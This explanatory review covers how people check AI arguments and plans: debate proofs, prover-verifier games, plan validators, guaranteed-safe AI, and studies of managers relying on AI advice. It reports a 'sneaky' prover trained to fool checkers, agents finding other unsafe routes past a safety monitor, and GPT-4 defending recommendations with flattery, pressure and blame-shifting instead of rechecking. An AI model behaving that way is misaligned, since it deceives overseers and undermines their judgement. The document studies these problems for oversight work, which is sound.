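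Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug works. If two thirds of the studies find that it does, a quarter of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each favourable study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%, however the errors are connected. They say this argument has a stability of 4, because the doubt about the conclusion is at most four times the doubt about each study. The argument with 1,000 necessary steps has a stability of 1,000.

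An honest prover can provably win if it has a stable argument and can correctly answer every question the argument raises. An estimator can keep a dishonest prover's winnings low even if the prover's argument is unstable, so the method would sometimes reject true conclusions rather than accept false ones. These results hold on average over many questions, so the method can be used to reward honesty in training, but its verdict on any one accelerator could still be wrong.

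The proof also leaves much for experiments to settle. The limit it sets on the estimator's work grows about eightfold for every extra claim at each step, or more than a billionfold for ten claims, so the prover can break a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the right answers in advance. This shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody could build one this way, so training would have to find it another way.

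The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that did not support the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates might treat mathematics separately. Mathematical arguments are often unstable, because one wrong step can ruin a proof, but a proof assistant can check every step. The debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use the estimator for claims about evidence. For the accelerator, Lean proofs might cover the calculations of the beam's path, but the claim that a new alloy will survive ten years of radiation would still need evidence from tests.

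### Training an AI to be checkable

Another approach is to train an AI to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried this with primary school maths problems whose answers were known. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to a summary by OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

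Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover plays one of two roles, chosen at random. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so it learns from the wrong solutions that fooled it.

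Over several rounds, people became better and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to check as the model's solutions had been before this training, and far more of them were correct. Surprisingly, solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, even though no person took part in the game. The method worked with verifiers about a thousandth of the prover's size, but poorly with one a tenth of that size or one as large as the prover.

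The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that one model could solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second could rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* builds on this idea and trains a "translator" to turn a fixed solver's answers into a checkable form. A translation is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it may not show how the solver found the answer.

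The game also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Its sneaky solutions began with obvious mistakes and ended with subtle ones, such as a single phrase wrongly turned into an equation, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. That result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. Sneaky solutions could be useful for training critics, but they also show why it isn't enough for a solution to look easy to check.

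The biggest limitation is that the researchers could reward the helpful prover for being correct only because the right answers were already known. When they rewarded the prover just for convincing the verifier, people became no better at judging its solutions. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for an accelerator or a business plan. An AI trained on maths might keep its clear style on such questions, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

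### Is checking easier than producing?

All of these methods depend on good work being easier to check than to produce. Jan Leike, one of Kirchner's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this is true of many tasks people care about, including AI alignment research. If he is right, people could hand much of that research to AI and check the results.

Sceptics answer that it may be easier to produce something that looks good than something that is good. Suppose only one in a thousand plans that would impress a certain reader would work. An AI that looks for an impressive plan will then usually find a bad one. Human experts make mistakes too, but they rarely choose them to get past a reviewer.

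The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks, because nobody picks plans at random from all the impressive ones. An engineer who tries to solve a problem and then writes up the solution is much more likely to produce a plan that works than random selection would be. The AI's aim and how closely the reader can examine the plan matter more. Someone with 45 seconds to read it may be easy to fool, but doing good work may be easier than fooling a team with several months and well-informed critics.

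The answer also depends on the kind of claim. A claim that something exists, such as a path through a maze or a mistake on page 1729, is usually easy to check once somebody produces it. It can be much harder to check that something does not exist. People generally trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, but the next one might succeed. The claim that a plan will work is partly a claim that no fatal flaw exists. Debate helps because an opponent looks for a flaw, and the judge can examine any the opponent finds. If the opponent finds none, how much the judge learns depends on the opponent's skill.

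McBurnett reports that people working with coding agents found many false statements in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Once they had pointed one out, others could see that it was false much more easily than they could have found it themselves. But if they had found none, readers still wouldn't have known whether anyone had looked hard enough.

### What the judge comes to know

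Even when a debate gives the right answer, the judge may learn very little about why it is right. Irving and colleagues write that the reason for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, while a debate shows one path through it. The judge of the long proof learns that one inference about functors is sound. If Alice was a strong opponent and this was the best objection she could find, the judge has good reason to accept the proof, but the soundness of that inference does not explain why the theorem is true.

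Dividing the work among many people has a similar result. A thousand people, each understanding one part of the accelerator's design, might together check all of it, though none of them could explain why the machine will work.

Sam Bowman sets a more demanding goal in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He hopes that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, it will ultimately rest on a case in which a person fully understood why the answer was correct. His group's main method is also debate, with a person moderating. His goal seems achievable for questions whose explanation a person could take in with enough help. If the explanation has a million steps and nobody can shorten it, a person can understand any one step but not the whole.

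After the holiday debate, the traveller knows that Bali beat Alaska and that the passport will come in time. But the debate didn't cover the weather in July, so if the trip moves from February to July, the traveller doesn't know whether Bali is still the better choice and has to ask for another debate.

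## How much of a real-world plan can be verified?

A computer can check every step of some plans, so those plans don't need a debate. Automated planning studies how programs can find and check a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard definition, in which each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. The preconditions must be true before anyone can take the action, and the effects are what it changes. The best plan is the sequence that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost.

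### Two vans and three orders

Suppose a delivery firm has two vans, each with room for 10 crates. It has to deliver 8 crates to a hotel, 6 to a school and 4 to a café by noon, without splitting any order. The vans leave the depot at 9:00, and unloading takes 15 minutes at each stop. The drive from the depot takes 50 minutes to the hotel, 60 to the school and 30 to the café. The drive from the café takes 45 minutes to the school and 30 to the hotel.

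The hotel's order doesn't fit in a van with either of the others, so the plan sends one van to the hotel and the other to the café and the school. This is the second van's part:

| Time | Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 9:00 | Load both orders | The van is at the depot with room for 10 crates | The van holds 10 crates |
| 9:00–9:30 | Drive to the café | The van is at the depot | The van is at the café |
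| 9:30–9:45 | Unload 4 crates | The van is at the café with its order | The café has its order |
| 9:45–10:30 | Drive to the school | The van is at the café | The van is at the school |
| 10:30–10:45 | Unload 6 crates | The van is at the school with its order | The school has its order |

A plan validator is a program that checks a plan by simulating it. It tests the first action's preconditions against the starting state, applies that action's effects, and does the same for each later action. Finally, it tests whether the goal has been met. Here it would confirm that both loads fit and that every customer has its crates by 10:45. If the plan had put the hotel's crates in the second van too, the validator would have rejected it at the first step.

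All of this concerns the firm's model of the morning. If there are roadworks on the way to the school, the validator will still use 45 minutes. If a clerk forgot to enter a florist's order, the goal won't include that order, and the plan will pass without it. Someone may also have entered noon as the deadline because the school serves lunch then, although the cook needs the food by 10:15. The van could meet that earlier time by going to the school first and still finish at the café by 11:15, but the validator passes both routes.

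The statement proved in a formal proof can also differ from what people meant, but for the Riemann hypothesis experts could check for this by reading a line or two that mathematicians had agreed on long before. There is no such long-agreed statement of what a delivery firm needs on a given morning.

### "Why not one van?"

A dispatcher who accepts that the plan is valid may still ask why it uses two vans. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) points out that people who trust their planner and their model can still reasonably ask why the planner found a particular plan.

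*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions that people ask: why the planner chose an action, why it didn't choose another, why its choice is cheaper or safer, why something can't be done, and, when events depart from the plan, why they need a new plan or why they don't. The paper warns against answers such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of almost any step. It also suggests that "why did you do that?" often means "why didn't you do what I would have done?"

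Such questions are called contrastive, and a planner can answer them by trying the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the question into an extra constraint, in this case that the plan may use only one van. The planner finds the best plan that obeys it. One van would have to go to the hotel, return to the depot, and then visit the café and the school. Even if reloading took no time, it would finish at 12:40, 40 minutes late. The dispatcher now knows why the firm needs two vans, and that one would be enough if the deadline were one o'clock.

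Other contrasts are harder to answer. If the dispatcher asks only that the second van not leave at 9:00, the planner might send it at 9:01. Fox and colleagues describe this problem, where a planner makes the change a person asked for and then returns to its original plan as soon as it can. The comparison also depends on what people want to minimise, since two vans are faster but need two drivers. When no plan exists, a program may be able to prove this by searching every possibility, but it is very hard to turn that search into a short argument someone can follow.

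The reason for a step may also come much later in the plan. In one case that Fox and colleagues describe, a planner for an electricity network reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would be too heavily loaded to make the change during the evening peak.

### When the planner and the person disagree

People often question a plan because their beliefs about the situation differ from its assumptions. If the dispatcher thinks each van holds 20 crates, using two vans looks wasteful, because one could visit all three customers in a single trip and finish at 11:50. It then helps to explain that each van holds only 10.

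Chakraborti and colleagues call this model reconciliation. They define an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the planner's plan look best, or at least closer to best. They usually look for the smallest set that is enough. In their example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the body. Someone who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks in its arm before carrying a block across the room. It is enough to tell them that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked in.

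However, such a short explanation can stop working. If the person later learns that the robot must also lower its body, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, the same plan will look impossible. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that still works whatever else the person learns about the planner's model.

In Chakraborti and colleagues' method, every correction brings the person's model closer to the planner's. But the firm may have bought bigger vans last week, in which case the dispatcher is right and the planner is wrong. They mention that a person could argue back and get the planner's model changed, but they don't develop the idea. For people who take advice from AI, correcting the planner may be the more valuable use of an explanation. In the van example, the validator passed a plan based on the wrong capacity, but the explanation includes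 that capacity, so the dispatcher can check it by looking inside a van.

The method also assumes that the planner knows what the person believes. It further assumes that the smallest correction is the best one, but people may not agree. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory.

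### Letting people check the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning system for people who don't know any formal language. The user describes a problem in English, and the language model GPT-4 proposes a plan. GPT-4 also turns the user's requirements into formal rules and translates each one back into English for the user to confirm. Sliders let the user choose how strict each rule should be. A model checker, a program that tests every state a plan passes through, then reports any broken rules so that GPT-4 can try again.

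Twelve people used the system for two tasks each, such as scheduling a busy week or escorting members of a quarrelling family to a counselling room. They also tried a version without the sliders, a version without the step for confirming rules, and GPT-4 alone. They rated the full system higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than both GPT-4 alone and the version that checked plans but didn't let them confirm the rules. Five people gave up on that version after at most two attempts, because it had misread their requirements and they couldn't correct it. One didn't trust its plans because "I can't verify that the constraints are 100% correct".

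The study was small and measured what people thought of the plans, not how many plans were right. But the people who gave up had a good reason, since a plan that passes a check against the wrong rules may be no better than an unchecked one.

Even experts can get such rules wrong. In one of Lee and colleagues' sample rules, a cleaning robot should work until it has finished or its battery dies. Under the formula printed beside it, the robot should work until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead, so a robot with a charged battery would satisfy the formula without cleaning anything. Translating formulas back into English may not reveal this mistake, because a language model might describe the intended rule instead of the formula it wrote.

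### Checking the plans of AI agents

Mistakes in the rules matter more when an AI carries out the plan itself. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the plans of AI agents that act through software tools. In the paper's example, an agent may cancel an airline booking only within 24 hours of purchase, and only after confirming that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. One draft plan looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan before the agent acts, because the plan never checks for flights already taken. Once the agent starts work, a monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and the agent can use the verified plan to find another way to finish.

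In tests on 207 tasks with four language models, the agents never broke a rule, while the best competing methods kept to the rules at most 93% of the time. The monitor blocks the same violations that the score counts, so the perfect score is not very impressive. The more informative result is that the agents completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as they did with the best competing method.

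Blocking an AI agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour by AI agents. In one study, a safeguard stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but the agents often found another unsafe way to do the job. In most settings, they completed fewer than one in twenty tasks correctly without doing anything unsafe.

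Dantas and colleagues conclude that writing the rules is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a standard planning language had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very uncertain, and newer models may translate better. In work by He and colleagues, the researchers also used a language model to draft their rules, but then checked by hand, clause by clause, that the rules covered the airline's policy.

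*As You Wish* (2026) describes a system for farm robots in which one language model writes the formal rules for a mission and a separate one verifies them in place of a person. The second model might catch a mistranslation, but neither can detect a hazard the farmer forgot to mention, such as a boggy field by the river.

### From deliveries to strategy

A business strategy also has a starting state, actions and a goal. Suppose an AI recommends that the delivery firm open a depot in the next city. The firm has $400,000 in cash. The depot would cost $20,000 a month to run and $60,000 to close. The plan is to close it after a year if it isn't covering its costs. A program can prove that the depot will lose at most $300,000, even if it never wins a customer. The proof needs no forecast of demand, and it shows that the firm can survive if the depot fails.

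The owner also wants to know whether the depot will make money, which is much harder to verify. The firm's vans use the same roads every day, so the firm can measure the travel times and correct its model, but it will open a depot in this city only once. If the AI estimates a 70% chance of success and the depot fails, the owner can't tell from that one result whether the estimate was wrong or the firm was unlucky.

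Rivals make the problem worse because they respond to what the firm does. A model can require the plan to succeed against every response within some range. But almost no plan will pass if the range is wide, and if it is narrow, the proof depends on somebody's guess about the rivals. The range may also leave out an important response, such as a rival retaliating by cutting prices in the firm's home city. The firm could then lose far more than $300,000 even though the limit still held, because the limit covers only the new depot.

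The goal may be incomplete too. The owner asked for profit and may not have thought to add that the firm's longest-serving drivers should not have to move. People often discover such a requirement only when they read a plan that violates it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to verify the actions of powerful AI systems in the real world. The approach has the same three parts as the delivery example. A world model describes what the AI's actions would cause, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the chance of harm without ruling it out. People don't have to understand the AI itself, because the verifier checks only what the AI proposes to do.

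Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough assurance. A self-driving car's record of a million safe miles may stop being a good guide to its safety once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. But a model of traffic can go out of date for the same reason.

They accept that any guarantee is only as good as the world model, and suggest including the model's uncertainty in the calculation. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that a 50-step plan is safe according to the model guarantees only about a 61% chance that the plan is safe in reality.

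Their proposal drew strong criticism. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replies to two critics in particular, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to models and not to the world, and that nobody can model the most serious threats well enough. For example, he thought proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

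Ammann answers that a model can be cautious without being exact. The delivery firm doesn't know how long each drive will take, but it may be sure that none will take more than twice as long as planned. Even if every drive took twice as long, the first van would finish by 10:55 and the second by noon. The firm can therefore prove that it will meet the deadline as long as no drive exceeds that limit, without predicting the traffic. For the virus, Ammann would check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and reject it if one could.

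This is a good answer to the claim that a useful model has to be complete, but a cautious model can rule out good plans. Ammann says her test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. If the delivery firm knew only that no drive would take more than three times as long as planned, it could no longer prove that the second van would be on time, even though the van would hardly ever be late. A cautious model of how rivals or customers might behave could easily rule out every strategy worth trying.

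Some of the argument was about how much the proposal promises. Dickson thought its supporters hoped to guarantee a failure rate of zero, and Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can instead limit the probability of harm. Ammann also recommends monitoring a system in use, so that a safer backup can take over if events stop matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. He is right that the word "guaranteed" is misleading, but monitoring makes sense if the guarantee is only about a model, because a proof can't show that the model still fits the world.

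The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Ammann thinks the approach suits supply chains and electrical grids, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Strategy often depends on a few rivals and customers, so much of it is a poor fit by Ammann's standard. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

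Since then, the largest project based on these ideas, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards software. Dalrymple used to direct the programme, and Ammann does now. It cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as the leading demonstration. ARIA says it changed course because AI was advancing faster than expected, so the change is not evidence that modelling the physical world had failed. One team is still working on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now developing tools with companies.

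In *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann sets out the programme's current plan. She expects AI to produce proofs on a far larger scale than people can. As it does, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit. She wants tools that help people put unspoken goals into words and that find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

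### What people still have to judge

The plan to open a depot shows how people and programs could divide the work.

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the firm have the cash for each step? | A program, given the costs |
| Can the depot lose more than $300,000? | A program, given the costs |
| Are the costs right? | The lease and suppliers' quotes |
| Does the model leave out anything important? | No complete test, but people who know the business can look for gaps |
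| How will rivals respond? | Nothing beforehand, though evidence can improve the estimate |
| Is this what the owner wants? | The owner, after seeing what the plan involves |

The owner doesn't need an explanation of the answers to the first two questions, because a program can check the arithmetic better than a person can. For the other questions, the owner needs reasons that show what the plan depends on, and asking a contrastive question is a good way to get them.

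Suppose the owner asks, "Why not wait a year?" The AI adds the delay as a constraint and finds that the best plan would then earn $90,000 less, almost entirely because a cheap warehouse is available only until March. The owner can check this by phoning the landlord. If the landlord would offer the same terms next year, most of the reason for opening now disappears, even though every step of the original plan was valid.

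## What happens when managers rely on an AI's reasons?

The delivery firm's owner learned something from asking "Why not wait a year?" because the answer led to a phone call. Managers can also ask an AI for its reasons and only read what it writes. Several experiments with business people show what can happen then, though nearly all of them predate the current models, and some used GPT-4, from 2023.

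### Consultants who pushed back

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues called "GenAI as a Power Persuader". In the study, 72 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers by asking it to clarify or justify them, or by pointing out inconsistencies. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how GPT-4 replied.

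When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it, at first by adding statistics and other information that supported its conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be open about its work, but kept the same conclusion. It then used a wider range of appeals, including displays of careful calculation and talk of what "we" were doing together. In one reply it shifted the blame to the consultant: "it seems you did not provide any financial data". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

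The consultants' questions were sensible, since a colleague who has to justify a figure will often go back to the spreadsheet and may find a mistake there. But GPT-4 could write another page of argument in seconds whether or not it had rechecked the data, and each page gave the consultant more to check.

Downes, who comments on research about learning and technology, objects that the model was already old and that the case may have had no correct answer. A student might also defend a reasonable solution against a professor. He has a point, because sticking to a recommendation is a fault only if the recommendation is bad. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong. But a count of rhetorical tactics doesn't show how often they changed a consultant's mind for the worse, or whether a human colleague would have used fewer.

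Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 were those who tried to check the model's work, about 70% never tried.

Models can also give in to pressure too easily. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models and found that persuasive pressure could get them to adopt false beliefs. Because a model may hold out when it is wrong or give way when it is right, its reaction to pressure is poor evidence about the answer, and asking "Are you sure?" is a weak test.

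Walsh reports that the researchers advise training employees to recognise these tactics, asking the AI for neutral replies, checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the first one's work. Training may be the least reliable of these. McGlauflin (2023) reports on earlier BCG research in which people given a 30-minute lesson on ChatGPT, including its limitations, did worse on a business problem than people given no lesson, apparently because the lesson made them overconfident. A lesson about persuasion might work better, but employees can check a figure in the company's accounts without being good at resisting persuasion.

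### A forecast of Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) compared advice from ChatGPT with advice from peers. They showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia. Each person privately predicted what the price would be in a month. Half of them could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half discussed Nvidia with their peers.

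The people who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The published summary suggests that ChatGPT's authoritative voice and detailed answers made its users' forecasts worse.

The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds, because everyone was predicting the same price on the same date. Suppose the share stands at $100, and one group predicts $110 on average while the other predicts $103. If the price ends the month at $101, the cautious group is closer, but if it ends at $112, the optimists are. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, says the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. Optimistic forecasts for such a stock could easily have been more accurate in a single month. The increase in confidence is stronger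 evidence because it doesn't depend on what the price did next.

It is also hard to see what ChatGPT could have said to justify that confidence. It might have pointed out that demand for AI chips was growing, which anyone could have confirmed. But other investors knew this too, so the share price probably reflected it already, and the claim would have been no reason to expect the price to rise further.

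### When the AI gives reasons for its verdict

Unlike these two experiments, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that gives reasons with one that doesn't. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons.

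Evaluators who saw the AI's verdict made better decisions than those who worked alone, whether or not they also saw its reasons. Those who saw the reasons followed the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only the verdict, so the extra agreement did about as much harm as good. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the AI more when its explanation was persuasive and consistent across the criteria. General experiments on overreliance have found similar results.

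They also found signs that written reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. This may be because it is easier to write a good case against an unusual idea than for it. A critic can truthfully say that nobody sells anything like it and that there is no data on demand, but both could be just as true of an idea that later succeeded.

### An adviser for small businesses in Kenya

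The way people use an AI's reasons matters most for its effect on their businesses, and few experiments measure that effect. Otis and colleagues measured it in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. A randomly chosen half could consult a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The researchers then tracked both groups' revenues and profits.

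The adviser made no clear difference on average, and the trial was large enough to rule out gains as big as those other studies had found for well-defined writing tasks. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well at the start benefited 0.27 standard deviations more than those who had been doing badly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* says that some businesses gained and others lost, and that the key factor was the entrepreneur's own judgement.

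Judgement might matter when different shops get the same advice. Suppose GPT-4's advice to two shopkeepers is to cut prices to attract customers. This could be good advice for a shop with unsold stock and terrible advice for one that makes only a few shillings on each sale. The explanation about attracting customers would sound equally reasonable to both owners. GPT-4 has only the information they typed in, so the owners have to notice which kind of shop they have.

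The owners who most needed advice benefited least from it. Successful entrepreneurs may have other advantages, though, since they probably have more cash to carry out a good suggestion and can recover more easily from a bad one.

### AI as a judge of strategies

An AI can also evaluate plans that people have written. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, each with 60 business models, and compared language models' rankings of them with those of human experts. They also varied the language model, the role it was told to play and the wording of the request.

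Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Combining evaluations removes errors that point in different directions. For example, if a model tends to favour whichever plan it reads first, showing it the plans in both orders cancels that out. But combining doesn't remove a preference that every evaluation shares, such as one for plans with lots of figures.

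A single explanation can therefore badly mislead a manager. If an AI recommends plan A today and plan B tomorrow, it can justify both fluently. A manager who asks only once sees one verdict with its reasons and can't tell that the next might be different. Asking ten times in separate conversations would reveal a split of, say, six to four, which the manager couldn't find by reading one answer carefully. But even if all ten verdicts agree, their agreement doesn't explain why the plan is better, and they may share the same mistake.

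In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Csaszar and colleagues concluded that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors could. Their evidence came from a leading accelerator (a programme that supports new companies) and a start-up competition.

These studies mostly measure whether the AI matches people's opinions, not whether the businesses succeeded. Investors back many companies that fail. An AI that agrees with them could save a lot of time in sorting applications, but it may also repeat their mistakes, with reasons they will find convincing because they would have given the same ones.

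The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than those in the studies of consultants and Kenyan businesses. They probably make fewer mistakes on a case like the clothing brands, but they may also be better at defending the mistakes they do make. Among newer persuasion experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used five frontier models, but its 2,012 participants were choosing an e-book. A manager deciding on an investment has more at stake and usually knows more about the subject.

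### Does it help to have a reason at all?

There would be little point in asking an AI for reasons if managers did no better even with good reasons of their own. The "theory-based view" of strategy holds that firms benefit from having a theory of how they will create value. Csaszar and colleagues discuss what AI might mean for this view, and researchers have tested part of it by teaching entrepreneurs to state such theories.

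*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials involving 759 firms, most of them new. All the entrepreneurs took a free course of the same length on the same topics. They learned to gather evidence through interviews, surveys and experiments, and to use tools such as the business model canvas, a one-page chart of things like a firm's customers, costs and sources of revenue.

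Half of them could use these tools however they liked. The other half had to explain why the parts of their business should work together to create value for customers. They then had to derive predictions that could prove false, test them, and revise their beliefs. In the London trial, for example, one entrepreneur who sold consumer electronics theorized that customers know little about technology and just want to solve a specific problem. If so, advertising a memory card as the solution for a particular device should work better than advertising it as a product. He tried this, and those cards sold much better than the others and came to make up a third of his business.

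The table shows how the firms that learned this "scientific approach" differed from the rest.

| Trial | Firms | Difference in share that gave up their idea | Difference in average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

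The clearest effect of the scientific approach was that more entrepreneurs abandoned their ideas. About a third of all the firms did so during the study, and the approach raised the share by almost ten percentage points. Entrepreneurs who had learned it also stopped about 2.7 weeks sooner on average.

The scientific approach also affected how often firms made a radical change, meaning a major change to what they offered or to whom. It made firms 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two. In the first Milan trial it had seemed to increase the number of radical changes, but the later trials did not confirm this.

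Camuffo and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. An entrepreneur estimates the chance that the current idea will succeed and commits to it if the chance is above some threshold. Otherwise, the entrepreneur switches to another idea that looks likely to pass, or stops if there isn't one. Having to state a theory makes people think of ways the idea could fail, so fewer ideas pass and more entrepreneurs stop. They also learn what a better idea would have to look like, so those who switch need fewer attempts.

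Giving up is good only if the idea was bad, and nobody can observe what the abandoned ideas would have earned. More people might have given up simply because the course discouraged them. But firms in the scientific group earned more on average even though more of them had given up, which is evidence against this explanation.

But the revenue figures are uncertain. Most firms earned little or nothing, while one took in up to €1.49 million. A firm like that raises the average of a group of 380 by about €3,900, so the estimate depends heavily on which group a few very successful firms were in. Taken individually, only the Turin trial found a clear effect on revenue. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises experiments of this kind, advises against expecting such training to affect new founders' chances of earning revenue within a few months. In another summary, it reports that more developed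 businesses gained more from such training in the short run.

Training in the scientific approach only slightly increased the entrepreneurs' use of theories and tests. Research assistants interviewed them regularly and scored this use from 0 to 5. The training raised the average score by about a third of a point.

### Was it the theory or the testing?

These trials don't show that the theories themselves helped. The scientific group also had to make predictions that could fail and design tests of them, while the other group only learned how to run tests. Strict testing may be enough, even without a theory of why an idea should succeed.

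Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025), in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, randomly assigned 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania to one of two courses, each with six half-day sessions. Both courses taught participants to turn their assumptions into predictions and test them quickly on customers. One course also taught participants to work out a theory first.

Both courses used the example of an entrepreneur who wants to sell bottled gas to households that cook with charcoal. Someone who only tests might interview families and single people, find that families care more about cooking quickly, and offer them a gas canister to try. Someone with a theory starts by asking why households use charcoal. The households may not know that gas is cleaner, find it too expensive, or have nowhere to buy it. Each explanation requires a different business. In the example, tests show that people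 could afford gas but not a full cylinder at once, so the entrepreneur lets them pay as they go.

Eight of the 76 entrepreneurs in the testing group gave up, almost the same rate as in the theory group, where seven of 75 did. None of the 51 applicants who took neither course gave up, but most of them lived outside the regions the courses served, so the comparison isn't fair. On this evidence, testing is enough to make people abandon an idea.

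But profits rose by about $1,494 more in the theory group than in the testing group over the 15 months of the study, which is more than the average Tanzanian earns in a year. If the theory made no difference, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time. Revenue also rose by $1,548 more in the theory group, but a gap of that size could more easily be luck. These figures leave out four businesses with exceptionally large sales. Three of them were in the theory group, so leaving them out did not create that group's advantage.

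Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the theory helped people see which parts of a business belong together. About three quarters of each group changed something, but the theory group was 20 percentage points more likely to have changed both the core of the business, such as its product or customers, and practical matters, such as its prices or sales channels. The gas example shows why this could matter. Letting people pay as they go changes the product, how the firm collects money and perhaps the equipment it needs.

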